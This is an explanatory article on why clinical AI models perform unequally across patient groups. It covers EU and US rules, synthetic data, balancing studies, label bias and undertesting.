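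The law firm DLA Piper, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), thinks the change offers a clearer route to testing systems such as healthcare triage, but notes that the new article creates no general obligation to test. The digital-rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), objects that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. Both can be right, since any permission to examine patients' ethnicity creates some risk of misuse. But the article only permits people to use records, so a hospital that never asked its patients about ethnicity still has no data to examine.

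The permission also took effect well before the duty. European lawmakers intended this to give providers time to prepare, but Article 10 will not oblige device makers to do anything until August 2028. Most devices already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit Article 10 and other requirements for devices where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and remove medical devices from almost all of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm.

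American rules put the responsibility on those who use a tool. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they involve AI. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The regulation does not cover tools for billing, scheduling and administration, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A model that reads only X-rays uses none of these characteristics as an input, so the duty to identify tools does not apply to it, but the general ban on discrimination does.

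Hospitals had to comply with the regulation by May 2025. The American College of Radiology warned at the time that a reorganization and the removal of online guidance had made the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions that October, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest, including the part on decision tools, remained in force.

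In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the civil-rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. Under that doctrine, a practice could break the rules because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The change matters because hospitals seldom intend their models to miss more disease in Black patients. HHS argued that the doctrine had encouraged institutions to balance people by race, and said it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. HHS did not mention Section 1557 in its announcement, so the effect on clinical AI is uncertain.

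### Can synthetic data fill the gap?

If real patients are out of reach, developers can generate artificial ones. For images they often use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture in small steps. The procedure for filling in a rare group is as follows:

1. Train the generator on real X-rays, together with each patient's diagnosis, age, sex and race.
2. Request a combination that the archive lacks, such as a collapsed lung in a woman over 80.
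3. Add the generated images to the real ones until the group has as many cases as the developer wants.
4. Train the diagnostic model on the mixture, then test it on real patients.

Ktena and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. Zhang and colleagues write that the images improved both accuracy and fairness across sex and race, but were less effective than real, representative data would be. They regard the method as a way to cover short-term gaps.

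Artificial images can help because the generator can combine features from different patients. It may have been trained on images of collapsed lungs in thousands of men and younger women, and of healthy lungs in many women over 80, which lets it produce images of collapsed lungs in women over 80. If nearly all the women over 80 in an archive are healthy, a diagnostic model may learn to treat signs of old age as evidence of health. Adding artificial images of sick women over 80 also weakens that false association.

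A generator can realistically combine one group's disease with another group's anatomy only if the disease looks much the same in both, which is not true of breast cancer in men and women. If its training data include breast tumors only from women, it will put a woman's tumor in a man's breast. Synthetic data are therefore least reliable when the disease looks different in the missing group, which is also when real cases would be most useful for training a model. Generating 2,500 images from 25 patients does not change this, because the new images contain no observations of any other patient. A generator trained on records from elsewhere may represent the group better, but only because somebody collected those records.

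Later work is more cautious about synthetic data. One curator Zhao and colleagues interviewed objected that it may fill in missing points but still follow the same underlying distribution, and others feared it would reproduce stereotypes. Curators who follow STANDING Together must declare any synthetic records and explain how they made them, because the method can introduce bias. Yet the EU's new article lets people use sensitive records only after they have ruled out synthetic data. Ruling it out is hard to do without circularity, because the direct way to check whether synthetic patients resemble a minority's real patients is to compare them with the real patients' records.

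## Does adding patients from a group help that group?

If a hospital retrains its model with several hundred more records from a group that was nearly absent from its archive, the model may improve for that group a lot, a little or not at all, and it can even get worse. The result depends mainly on why the model was making mistakes.

### Three sources of error

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error in a subgroup into noise, bias and variance. To picture these, suppose a team trains the same type of model a hundred times, each time on a different random sample of patients, and then runs all hundred on one X-ray.

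*Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. If 100 patients have X-rays that look identical, and 80 have an enlarged heart, the best answer is "enlarged", which is wrong for the other 20. *Bias*, in the narrower statistical sense used here, is the error that arises when the hundred models' usual answer differs from the best answer, often because the type of model is too simple for the task. *Variance* is the error that arises when individual models differ from the usual answer because of which patients happened to be in their samples.

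For subgroup a, the three parts add up:

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

N, B and V stand for the noise, bias and variance, averaged over the subgroup's patients. The disparity between subgroups 0 and 1 is therefore

disparity = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

The same split applies to the false negative and false positive rates. In yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the usual answer is wrong, because a model that gives the other answer is right.

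A model may have equal error rates in two subgroups because one is harder to predict and the other has too few patients. Adding patients to the smaller subgroup would lower its error rate and create a disparity, although nobody would be worse off.

For a given type of model, adding patients reduces only the variance. Each patient's peculiarities matter less in a larger sample, so the hundred models' predictions become more alike. Noise depends on what the hospital measures about each patient, and bias depends on the type of model, so adding patients changes neither. A team with more data can also use a more flexible model, and that change of model may reduce bias.

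Chen and colleagues describe the effect of sample size with a learning curve:

error_a(n_a) = α_a × n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a

n_a is the number of training patients from the subgroup. The first term shrinks as n_a grows, at a rate set by β_a. The last term, δ_a, is the noise plus any remaining bias, and adding patients cannot bring the error below it. The table shows an invented subgroup B with α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 12%. Subgroup A has plenty of patients and an error of 6%.

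| Training patients from B | Error that more patients can remove | Error that remains | Total error in B | Gap to A (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 12% | 22% | 16 |
| 400 | 5% | 12% | 17% | 11 |
| 1,600 | 2.5% | 12% | 14.5% | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 12% | 13% | 7 |
| No limit | 0% | 12% | 12% | 6 |

The first 300 extra patients cut the error by five points, while the last 8,400 cut it by one and a half. Six points of the gap would remain no matter how many patients were recruited.

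Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two subgroups, no model can have equal errors in both unless developers give it more information or make it worse than it needs to be. They recommend giving it more information. Developers can look for clusters of patients in whom the error differs most between subgroups, then measure something else about those patients, which for an enlarged heart might be a blood test. In their experiments, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and book reviews, collecting more data often reduced disparities without making predictions less accurate.

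The split is hard to measure in practice. A team can estimate variance by retraining on random parts of its data, but noise is very hard to estimate for data as complex as images. It is also hard to predict from a small sample where a learning curve will flatten, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data still dominates. Chen and colleagues left wrong labels out of their analysis, so their "noise" does not include diagnoses that doctors systematically missed in a group.

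### Balancing men and women in chest X-rays

An early experiment seemed to show that balancing men and women in the training data reduces bias. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognize 14 chest diseases in images from the NIH archive and varied the share of women in the training set from none to all. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's images contained the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment 20 times and confirmed the pattern on CheXpert and with two other types of network.

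Larrazabal and colleagues found that models did worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. When a quarter of the training images were of women, the average AUC for women was still significantly lower than with an even split. Raising women's share from half to all brought them no measurable gain, so a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. The researchers concluded that regulators should include explicit recommendations on gender balance.

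However, according to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), performance gaps between the sexes persisted in models trained on balanced datasets, and some were large. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes models trained only on women that still detected pneumothorax and pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) less well in women than in men.

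One explanation for a disparity that remains after balancing is noise in the images. The shadow of the breast can hide part of the lung, which makes some X-rays of women harder to read, even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this idea and concluded that physiology was not the main cause. The models' relative performance on men and women differed strongly between the NIH and CheXpert archives, which is hard to explain by anatomy because women's anatomy is the same in both. How each archive was assembled probably matters more, although nobody has fully explained the gap. A remaining disparity therefore doesn't prove that a group's disease is harder to detect.

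### Adding patients from another hospital

In the learning-curve formula, the new patients come from the same source as the old ones. Developers have often used up that source already, so they turn to other hospitals, where the patients, the equipment and the habits of the staff may differ. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested what happens then. (Chen is the same Irene Chen who co-wrote the 2018 paper.)

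They used eICU, a public database of American intensive-care stays, and picked the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each. For each hospital, they did the following:

1. Train a model on 1,000 of its patients and test it on 400 others.
2. Add 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals, retrain, and test again on the first hospital's patients.
3. Repeat this with each of the other hospitals.
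4. For comparison, add 1,000 more of the first hospital's own patients.

The model's overall performance often improved while its performance for some subgroups got worse. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy for patients in the category "Other" fell almost every time. At another, overall and White accuracy rose while accuracy for Black and Other patients sometimes fell significantly. At a third, every addition raised the overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients. White patients made up 63% to 86% of patients at these three hospitals, so the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance for White patients.

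The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers added the best, middling or worst choice of hospital. The figures are averages for logistic regression, the simplest of the three model types they used.

| Subgroup | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |

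Doubling the training set with data from a middling hospital raised performance by about one point or less. The "best" column also overstates the likely gain, because the researchers could identify the best hospital only after seeing the test results.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. The hospital where results worsened for patients in the "Other" category had recorded only 132 such patients, about 5% of its total. A test group of 400 would include about 21 of them, so one extra mistake would lower accuracy for the category by nearly five percentage points. The researchers averaged over five divisions of the data, which helps, but all five draw on the same 132 patients.

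The problem is worse in their second dataset, from a Boston hospital, where the models predicted death in hospital and each type of admission counted as a separate source. Adding planned admissions to the training data for urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. Tan and colleagues question whether such a trade-off is desirable. The urgent admissions included only 16 Hispanic patients, so one patient changes the group's accuracy by about six points, and the fall may be due to chance.

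Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule that would tell developers which hospital to choose. They tried three:

- choose the hospital where the subgroup makes up the largest share of patients;
- choose the hospital with the largest number of patients from the subgroup;
- choose the hospital whose patients from the subgroup most resemble those at the first hospital.

To measure resemblance, they trained a classifier to guess which hospital a patient came from, and considered the patients alike if it did no better than chance. With logistic regression, none of the three rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy. The hospital receiving the new data mattered more, since some hospitals gained from almost any addition and others from hardly any.

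With a neural network designed for measurements taken over time, all three rules did predict which additions would help Black patients, but not which would help anyone else. This makes the rules unreliable, as the researchers also concluded. The result doesn't settle whether they would work better with larger samples.

### Mean discrepancy

One quantity did track the changes in accuracy. Tan and colleagues call it mean discrepancy, and for a given subgroup it is

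discrepancy = |share of patients the model flags − share of patients who have the outcome|

Suppose a subgroup has 100 patients and 20 of them have the outcome, but the model flags 35. At least 15 flags must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 85%. In general, accuracy is at most 1 minus the discrepancy between the share of patients flagged and the share who have the outcome.

Adding a hospital's data can change the discrepancy because outcomes are more common in some places than in others. If the new hospital's patients are much sicker, the retrained model may flag more people everywhere, including people in a subgroup that was never at high risk. In the experiments, a minority subgroup's accuracy tended to rise when an addition reduced its discrepancy and fall when an addition increased it. The researchers therefore suggest choosing the source that reduces the discrepancy most.

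This advice is useful but has two drawbacks. First, the relationship is partly arithmetic, because a large discrepancy lowers accuracy whatever its cause. Second, a small discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In the example, a model that flags 20 patients, all of them wrongly, has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 60%.

The other drawback is that to calculate the discrepancy, a developer must already have the new hospital's data, retrain the model on them, and test it on patients from the subgroup whose outcomes are known, who are in short supply. The measure can therefore help a developer reject a harmful dataset, but not decide whom to recruit. If the model's only fault is that it flags too many or too few people in a subgroup, changing the threshold may be an easier fix.

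### When a model already treats two groups alike

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied whether the number of images from each subgroup matters when the total number of training images is fixed. They found that it depends on how a pretrained model represents the patients.

Such a model converts each image into a long list of numbers, called a latent representation, and its last layer uses that list to make a diagnosis. Each list can be treated as a point in space. Suppose the points for all patients with fluid around the lungs are colored by sex. If the colors mix, the model represents the disease the same way in both sexes, and a last layer trained only on men should work on women. If the colors form two clusters, the last layer can learn to recognize the disease in men without learning to recognize it in women. The *latent separation hypothesis*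 is that the mix of subgroups in the training data matters only to the extent that the subgroups form separate clusters.

Alloula and colleagues measure separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all regions of the space, between the share of men's points and the share of women's points that fall in a region. It is 0 if the two groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The measure compares only patients with the same label, so a difference in how common the disease is does not count as separation.

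They also prove a theorem, which assumes the following:

- The label and the subgroup each have two possible values.
- The representation stays fixed, and developers retrain only the part of the model that reads it.
- Developers retrain that part twice, on datasets that differ only in their mix of subgroups.
- Both versions face the same test patients.
- For each label, the distance between the two subgroups is at most ε.

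Write Acc′ and Acc″ for the overall accuracy of the two versions, and Acc′_a and Acc″_a for their accuracy in subgroup a. Then

|Acc′_a − Acc″_a| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

If ε is 0.02 and the two versions differ by one point in overall accuracy, their accuracy in any subgroup can differ by at most five points. When two subgroups look alike to the model, its accuracy in either one is within ε of its overall accuracy, so each version can add up to two points to the one-point overall difference.

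The theorem works for balanced accuracy, which weights sick and healthy patients equally and which the researchers used in their experiments. For ordinary accuracy, the disease must also be about equally common in both subgroups. Suppose two subgroups are the same size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other have the disease. A model that flags everybody and a model that flags nobody are both right half the time overall, but their accuracies differ by 80 points in each subgroup, even if ε is zero.

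The bound can also rule out a large effect of the mix when separation is low, but high separation does not guarantee that the mix will matter. The bound is loose in practice, too. In a demonstration with red and green images of handwritten digits, the measured distance between the colors was roughly 0.08, about what a random split would give. Color had almost no effect on accuracy, but the bound at that distance still allows a difference of 16 points.

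The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Alloula and colleagues built 11 training sets of equal size for each pair of subgroups, with the share of one subgroup rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They fitted a straight line to the subgroup's balanced accuracy. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy rises by ten points as the share goes from nothing to everything. In their main comparison, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. These are some of the averages when they retrained the whole model:

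| Task | Subgroups compared | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (chest X-rays) | White and non-White | −0.003 |
| | Women and men | 0.004 |
| | Under 60 and over 60 | 0.009 |
| | Portable and fixed machine | 0.026 |
| | Side and frontal view | 0.034 |
| Malignant skin lesions (photographs) | Women and men | 0.058 |
| | Under 50 and over 50 | 0.049 |
| | Center of the body and limbs | 0.082 |
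| | Source of the images | 0.129 |

In the chest X-rays, the mix of races and sexes hardly mattered, while the machine and the view mattered somewhat. In the skin images, every characteristic mattered, especially the source of the images. The slopes correlated with the measured separation in each dataset. The usual explanations predicted the slopes less well. A subgroup's rarity in the original data did not predict how much it gained from a larger share, and poor initial performance on a subgroup predicted gains in the chest X-rays but not in the skin images.

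The chest X-ray result seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that the mix of sexes did matter. The studies differed in several ways, including the archive and the number of diseases. Alloula and colleagues also retrained a model that had already learned from a random sample of their archive, with about as many women as men, so even the model retrained on 0% women had earlier been trained on women's X-rays. When they trained models from scratch, separation still predicted which subgroups were harmed by being left out.

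They also tried two foundation models, each pretrained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the later training data by sex or race made little difference. Balancing by view or type of procedure raised average accuracy in the subgroups by two or three points. A developer with a limited budget could use the distances to decide what to balance first, which in chest X-rays may well be equipment.

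The study kept the total number of images fixed, so every image added for one group displaced an image of another. It doesn't show that a larger dataset would fail to help. The categories were also broad, and "non-White" may hide differences between communities. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their result as an excuse not to collect data from marginalized groups.

### Two studies of heart recordings

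Two studies of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, appear to disagree about whether balancing patient groups in the training data matters. For *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (2023), Kaur, Hughes and colleagues trained a network to predict who would develop heart failure within five years. Their data came from 326,518 patient encounters at Stanford Hospital, with 59,817 new cases of heart failure. They tested the model on 160,312 ECGs.

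Among patients aged 40 or under, the model's AUC was 0.69 for Black patients, compared with 0.80 for White, 0.81 for Hispanic and 0.82 for Asian patients. The gap was largest among women. Only 127 of the young Black patients in the test developed heart failure, so the 0.69 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.75), but even the top of that range is below the other groups' results. Dividing the patients by race alone did not reveal this disparity, since the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79 in every group.

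Kaur and colleagues then tried to repair the model with data. A dataset with equal numbers of patients from the four racial groups did not remove the disparity, and neither did training a separate model for each group. Giving the model each patient's race, age and sex narrowed the gap, partly because the model became worse for everyone else.

The balanced set is a weak test of whether more data would help. Kaur and colleagues made it by sampling every group down to the size of the smallest, which cut the training set from 88,084 ECGs to 27,176. This raised Black patients' share but added no Black patients, and it removed most of the other patients. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of balance from the effect of a smaller dataset.

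Adding more young Black patients may help. Healthy Black women more often have ECG patterns that doctors would read as signs of disease in White patients, and a model trained mostly on White patients may mistake them for disease. The labels may also be a cause, because they came from diagnosis codes, and heart failure may go undiagnosed more often in Black patients and in women.

Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, went further than balancing and left whole groups out of the training data. Their model used ECGs to detect weakly pumping hearts, defined as those that push out less than 40% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. They trained it on men only, women only, White patients only, non-White patients only, or a mixture, and kept the training set the same size for each comparison.

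| Patients tested | AUC with none of them in training | AUC with only them in training | AUC with a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| Men | 0.858 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| White | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Black | 0.925 | 0.908 (all non-White) | 0.916 |
| Asian | 0.907 | 0.900 (all non-White) | 0.925 |

The model performed about three points worse on men when the training set contained only women. It performed slightly better on women when trained on men than when trained on women, possibly because weak hearts were more common among the men, which gave it more cases to learn from. The race of the patients in the training set made even less difference.

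Pretraining is one possible explanation for why this model performed so well. The researchers had pretrained it on 983,200 ECGs from other collections, giving it a quarter of each recording and training it to reconstruct the rest, a task that needs no labels. The model had therefore already learned what a wide variety of ECGs look like before the last stage of training, which was the only stage limited to men. Alloula and colleagues would predict this result if the model's representations of men and women barely differed, but Hsieh and colleagues did not measure how separate they were.

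The label was also better. Every patient in the study had an ultrasound scan within 30 days of the ECG, so the label was a measurement of the heart at about that time. The Stanford model had to predict a diagnosis that a doctor might make up to five years later, which depends on events that no ECG can reveal and on whether the patient sees a doctor at all. The Stanford task therefore involves more noise, and the amount may differ between groups.

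The newer study could also have missed a disparity like the one at Stanford, where results by race alone looked reassuring too. Hsieh and colleagues reported results by sex and by race, but not for race and age combined, and their patients averaged 67 years old. Four of the 12 authors also work for a company, Carelog. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that regulators might reconsider strict demands for demographic balance, but warn that their findings may not apply to other tasks and that an equal AUC does not rule out unequal calibration or error rates.

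### Balancing with invented patients

Developers with small datasets often can't spare any records, so they balance the groups by adding artificial ones. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, did this with two public datasets often used to build heart disease models. One records deaths among 299 people with heart failure, 105 of them women. The other records coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. They also reviewed 60 papers on such models in full, and only three drew attention to sex differences in performance.

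The researchers used a method called SMOTE, which creates a new record with values between those of two similar real ones. If one woman has a cholesterol level of 200 and a similar woman has 240, the new record might have 225. They trained each model 100 times and averaged the results. "Missed" means that the model failed to flag a patient who died or had the disease.

| | Heart failure, original data | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original data | Coronary disease, balanced |
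|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women missed | 36% | 85% | 25% | 5% |
| Men missed | 28% | 67% | 13% | 12% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 76% | 86% | 88% |

Balancing made results much worse in one dataset and much better in the other. Straw and colleagues suggest that the two diseases may differ, or that mixing men and women whose warning signs conflict can make a model less accurate.

Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of balancing. In the heart-failure data, the models also missed far more men, even though nobody had altered the men's records, so something else in the procedure probably made the models worse. The published error rates also imply that at most about a quarter of the women in the balanced test data had died, compared with a third of the real women. If so, the invented women had a lower death rate than the real ones, which could teach a model to flag fewer women.

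The successful result has a different weakness, which is that the fall from 25% to 5% may partly reflect an easier test. The sizes of the training sets suggest that the researchers generated the artificial women before dividing the data into training and test sets. If so, the test set included artificial women, some of them based on real women in the training set, and such patients would be unusually easy for a model to get right.

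### When more data should help

Taken together, these experiments suggest some checks for a developer to make before paying for more patients from a group.

| More patients should help if | How to check | What to do if not |
|---|---|---|
| The group's error is still falling as its numbers grow | Train on a quarter, a half and all of its records, and compare the errors | Measure something else about each patient, or try a more flexible model |
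| The model represents the group's disease differently from other patients' disease | Measure the separation between groups with the same label | Collect good records from anyone, and balance by equipment first |
| The new patients resemble those the model will serve, and have the outcome about as often | Retrain with a small batch, then compare the flagged share with the true share in the group | Look for another source, or leave that one out |
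| The new records describe real people and do not replace useful records of others | Count the patients in each group before and after | Keep the existing data and add to them |

The imaginary hospital, for example, might buy 200 records before committing to 2,000. All four checks require enough test patients from the group to distinguish an improvement from chance.

The checks also assume that the labels are right, because a model that merely learns to reproduce doctors' omissions will also seem to improve.

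## What if the records are wrong about some groups?

A hospital's records can be wrong even when they cover every patient it has treated, have no blank fields, and include every group in its right proportion. Doctors miss diseases or don't order the tests that would find them, instruments give wrong readings, and specialists misread images. Label bias arises when the resulting labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one subgroup than for another.

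Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors diagnose only 70 of them. The records then list 70 patients as ill and 930 as healthy. A developer trains a model that reproduces those records perfectly. In the table, which uses invented figures, most of the missed patients belong to subgroup B.

| | All patients | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
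| Ill | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ill, diagnosed and flagged by the model | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Ill but never diagnosed | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Sensitivity measured against the records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 90% | 50% |

The model misses 30 ill patients but scores 100% against the records in both subgroups. Recruiting more patients from subgroup B wouldn't help if the same doctors kept missing half the cases. A better model might even look worse, because if it recognized ten of the 30 undiagnosed patients, the developer would count ten false positives.

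### Proportional data from unequal care

Developers often answer questions about bias by pointing to the makeup of their data. The anthropologist Kadija Ferryman describes one such exchange in an essay for the University of Oslo. At an online conference on a tool for detecting prostate cancer, she asked how the developers had taken racial disparities into account. She was told that their dataset was representative, with each racial group present in proportion to its size. Ferryman objects that including every group is only a start, because it also matters how the data represent each one.

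Black men in the United States develop and die of prostate cancer more often than White men. They are also less likely to get diagnostic MRI scans or the treatment that guidelines recommend, and they wait longer for treatment. Some research finds that Black and White men who receive similar care have similar outcomes. Even a model trained on a proportional sample could therefore learn that Black men do worse, when part of the reason is that they received worse care.

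In Ferryman's other example, from interviews about precision medicine, one interviewee explained that American guidelines made it harder for Black people to get screened for lung cancer. Without early screening, doctors find cancers late, so Black patients appear in the data with more advanced disease. Those labels are correct, so relabelling cannot stop a developer from treating advanced disease as a characteristic of Black patients instead of a consequence of late screening. Ferryman wants anthropologists, sociologists and historians on development teams because somebody has to know how the records came about.

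She does not estimate in her essay how much any of this worsens a model's performance. Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels, at least, by introducing them deliberately.

### Adding errors on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared two ways of damaging a dataset. They either removed patients from one group or kept them and recorded some of the ill ones as healthy. They used the NIH chest X-rays, with one image per patient, and ran the experiment as follows:

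1. Set aside a tenth of the images for testing and leave their labels alone.
2. In the rest, remove a share of the women, or change the labels of a share of the ill women to "healthy".
3. Train a model to recognize the archive's chest conditions.
4. Subtract its sensitivity in women from its sensitivity in men, averaging over the conditions.
5. Repeat the training ten times and average the results.

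They did the same with Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,600 skin photographs, removing or mislabelling patients with the two darkest of six skin types. The model had to tell tumors from other skin conditions. In the table, a gap of 0.06 means sensitivity was six percentage points lower in the group whose data was damaged.

| Share of the group removed, or of its ill members mislabelled | X-rays: gap after removing women | X-rays: gap after mislabelling ill women | Skin: gap after removing dark skin | Skin: gap after mislabelling tumors on dark skin |
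|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Labelling one in five ill women as healthy widened the gap in sensitivity between men and women more than removing every woman from the training data did. A model trained only on men can still learn the signs of disease that both sexes share. In the X-rays, removing women cut the training set by nearly half but lowered sensitivity only slightly for both sexes, and a little more for women. When ill women are mislabelled, the model learns that signs of disease in women are normal. Men's sensitivity stayed about the same while women's fell, so almost all of the added gap came from ill women whom the model no longer flagged.

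The researchers also asked whether a group with some wrong labels is better off in the training data or out of it. In the skin photographs, including patients with dark skin harmed that group when a fifth of the tumors were mislabelled. The gap was 0.11 without these patients and 0.16 with them.

This finding is less secure than the main one. The skin result varied widely between runs, and the published X-ray figures conflict. The gaps in the table imply that women were three points better off left out, but the researchers' direct comparison lists a three-point advantage for including them. The largest effect, 13 points, was for unmarried people in American census data on income. For medicine, the result is best read as a warning that including a mislabelled group can leave it worse off. Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to treat it as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend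 using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups for testing first and for training second.

### Why proxy features make wrong labels worse

None of these models received the patient's sex or skin type as an input, but they could still harm one group selectively because of proxy features, which are inputs from which sex or skin type can be inferred. Ceccon and colleagues measured how strong the proxies were by training a second model to predict sex or skin type from the same inputs. Its AUC was 0.998 for sex in the X-rays and 0.89 for skin type in the photographs.

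Suppose a hospital has a set of patients, half of them women, whose X-rays look alike except for the signs of their sex. 60% of the patients are ill, and the hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The table gives the risk that a well-fitted model would predict.

| Ill women recorded as healthy | Women, if the model can infer sex | Men, if the model can infer sex | Everyone, if it cannot |
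|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| All | 0% | 60% | 30% |

When 20% of ill women are mislabelled, a model that can infer sex stops flagging the women but still flags the men, whereas a model that cannot infer sex spreads the error across everyone and keeps all of these patients above the threshold for flagging. When all ill women are mislabelled, hiding sex from the model closes the gap only because it stops flagging the men too.

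The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues followed this pattern. They also used five non-medical datasets, and in the two where the group was hardest to infer, even mislabelling every positive case did not significantly change the gap. In one of those two, on employment, the wrong labels lowered sensitivity for the other group too. When the researchers deleted the strongest proxies one at a time from two of the five datasets, mislabelling had less effect on the gap. Developers can do this with a spreadsheet that has a column for each fact, but in an X-ray, sex shows in the breast tissue and the size of the chest, which they cannot delete without losing part of the picture of the lungs.

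Ceccon and colleagues treated the archives' original labels as correct, including the text-mined labels of the NIH X-rays. Their experiments therefore measure the harm from additional errors but cannot show how biased the archives were to begin with. If radiologists had already overlooked more disease in women than in men, for example, the true starting gap would be larger than the reported 0.01.

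Second, the researchers randomly chose which patients to mislabel. Doctors' mistakes are rarely random, because mild or unusual cases are easier to miss than obvious ones.

Developers who lack trustworthy labels can look for indirect signs of trouble. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure that averages two differences:

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC_men − AUC_women) + (P_1 − P_2)]

P_1 is the probability that the model ranks an ill man above a healthy woman, and P_2 is the probability that it ranks an ill woman above a healthy man. In nearly all the researchers' datasets, the measure rose as they added wrong labels, but it would also rise if the disease were harder to detect in women. They accept that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from data that record a real difference, so they advise developers to find and compare several possible labels.

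### Patients whom nobody tested

One common source of non-random errors is the decision to order a test. Developers often take their labels from test results, because paying experts to read thousands of charts costs too much. Many then count every untested patient as healthy. Some models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on labels of this kind. If y is 1 for an ill patient and t is 1 for a tested one, the recorded label is

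ỹ = y × t

so an ill patient whom nobody tests gets a zero, just as a healthy one does. Leaving out the untested patients is not an easy alternative, since the model might then apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors choose to test.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what happens when doctors test some groups more than others. They call a difference in testing rates "disparate censorship" and distinguish it from undertesting, in which patients at the same risk have different chances of being tested. A healthier group may need fewer tests, so rates can differ without undertesting, and they can be equal even when a group with more disease is tested too little.

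Chang and colleagues used proofs and simulated patients to work out when undertesting leads to a gap in AUC, and found that it depends on how the groups differ.

If the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the disease works the same way in both, no gap appears. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so the missing diagnoses affect its performance in both equally. Hiding sex in the calculation above has the same effect.

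If one group is at higher risk but the same signs mean the same thing in everyone, the effect of undertesting depends on which group is undertested. Undertesting the high-risk group created an AUC gap that grew with the number of missed cases. When the researchers undertested the low-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when they recorded nearly all of that group's ill patients as healthy. The model could learn the signs of disease from the other group, whose labels were correct.

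If the signs of the disease differ between the two groups, this help from the other group is less reliable. Women having a heart attack, for example, may have different symptoms from men. A doctor who orders tests based on men's typical symptoms will test the wrong women, and the records will miss some of those at highest risk. In the simulations, the gap widened as the signs of disease differed more and as testing became less equal. A gap need not arise if doctors test patients in each group strictly in order of risk, because the records still rank the patients correctly.

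These results assume perfectly accurate tests and a disease that the recorded signs fully determine. They also concern ranking, not calibration.

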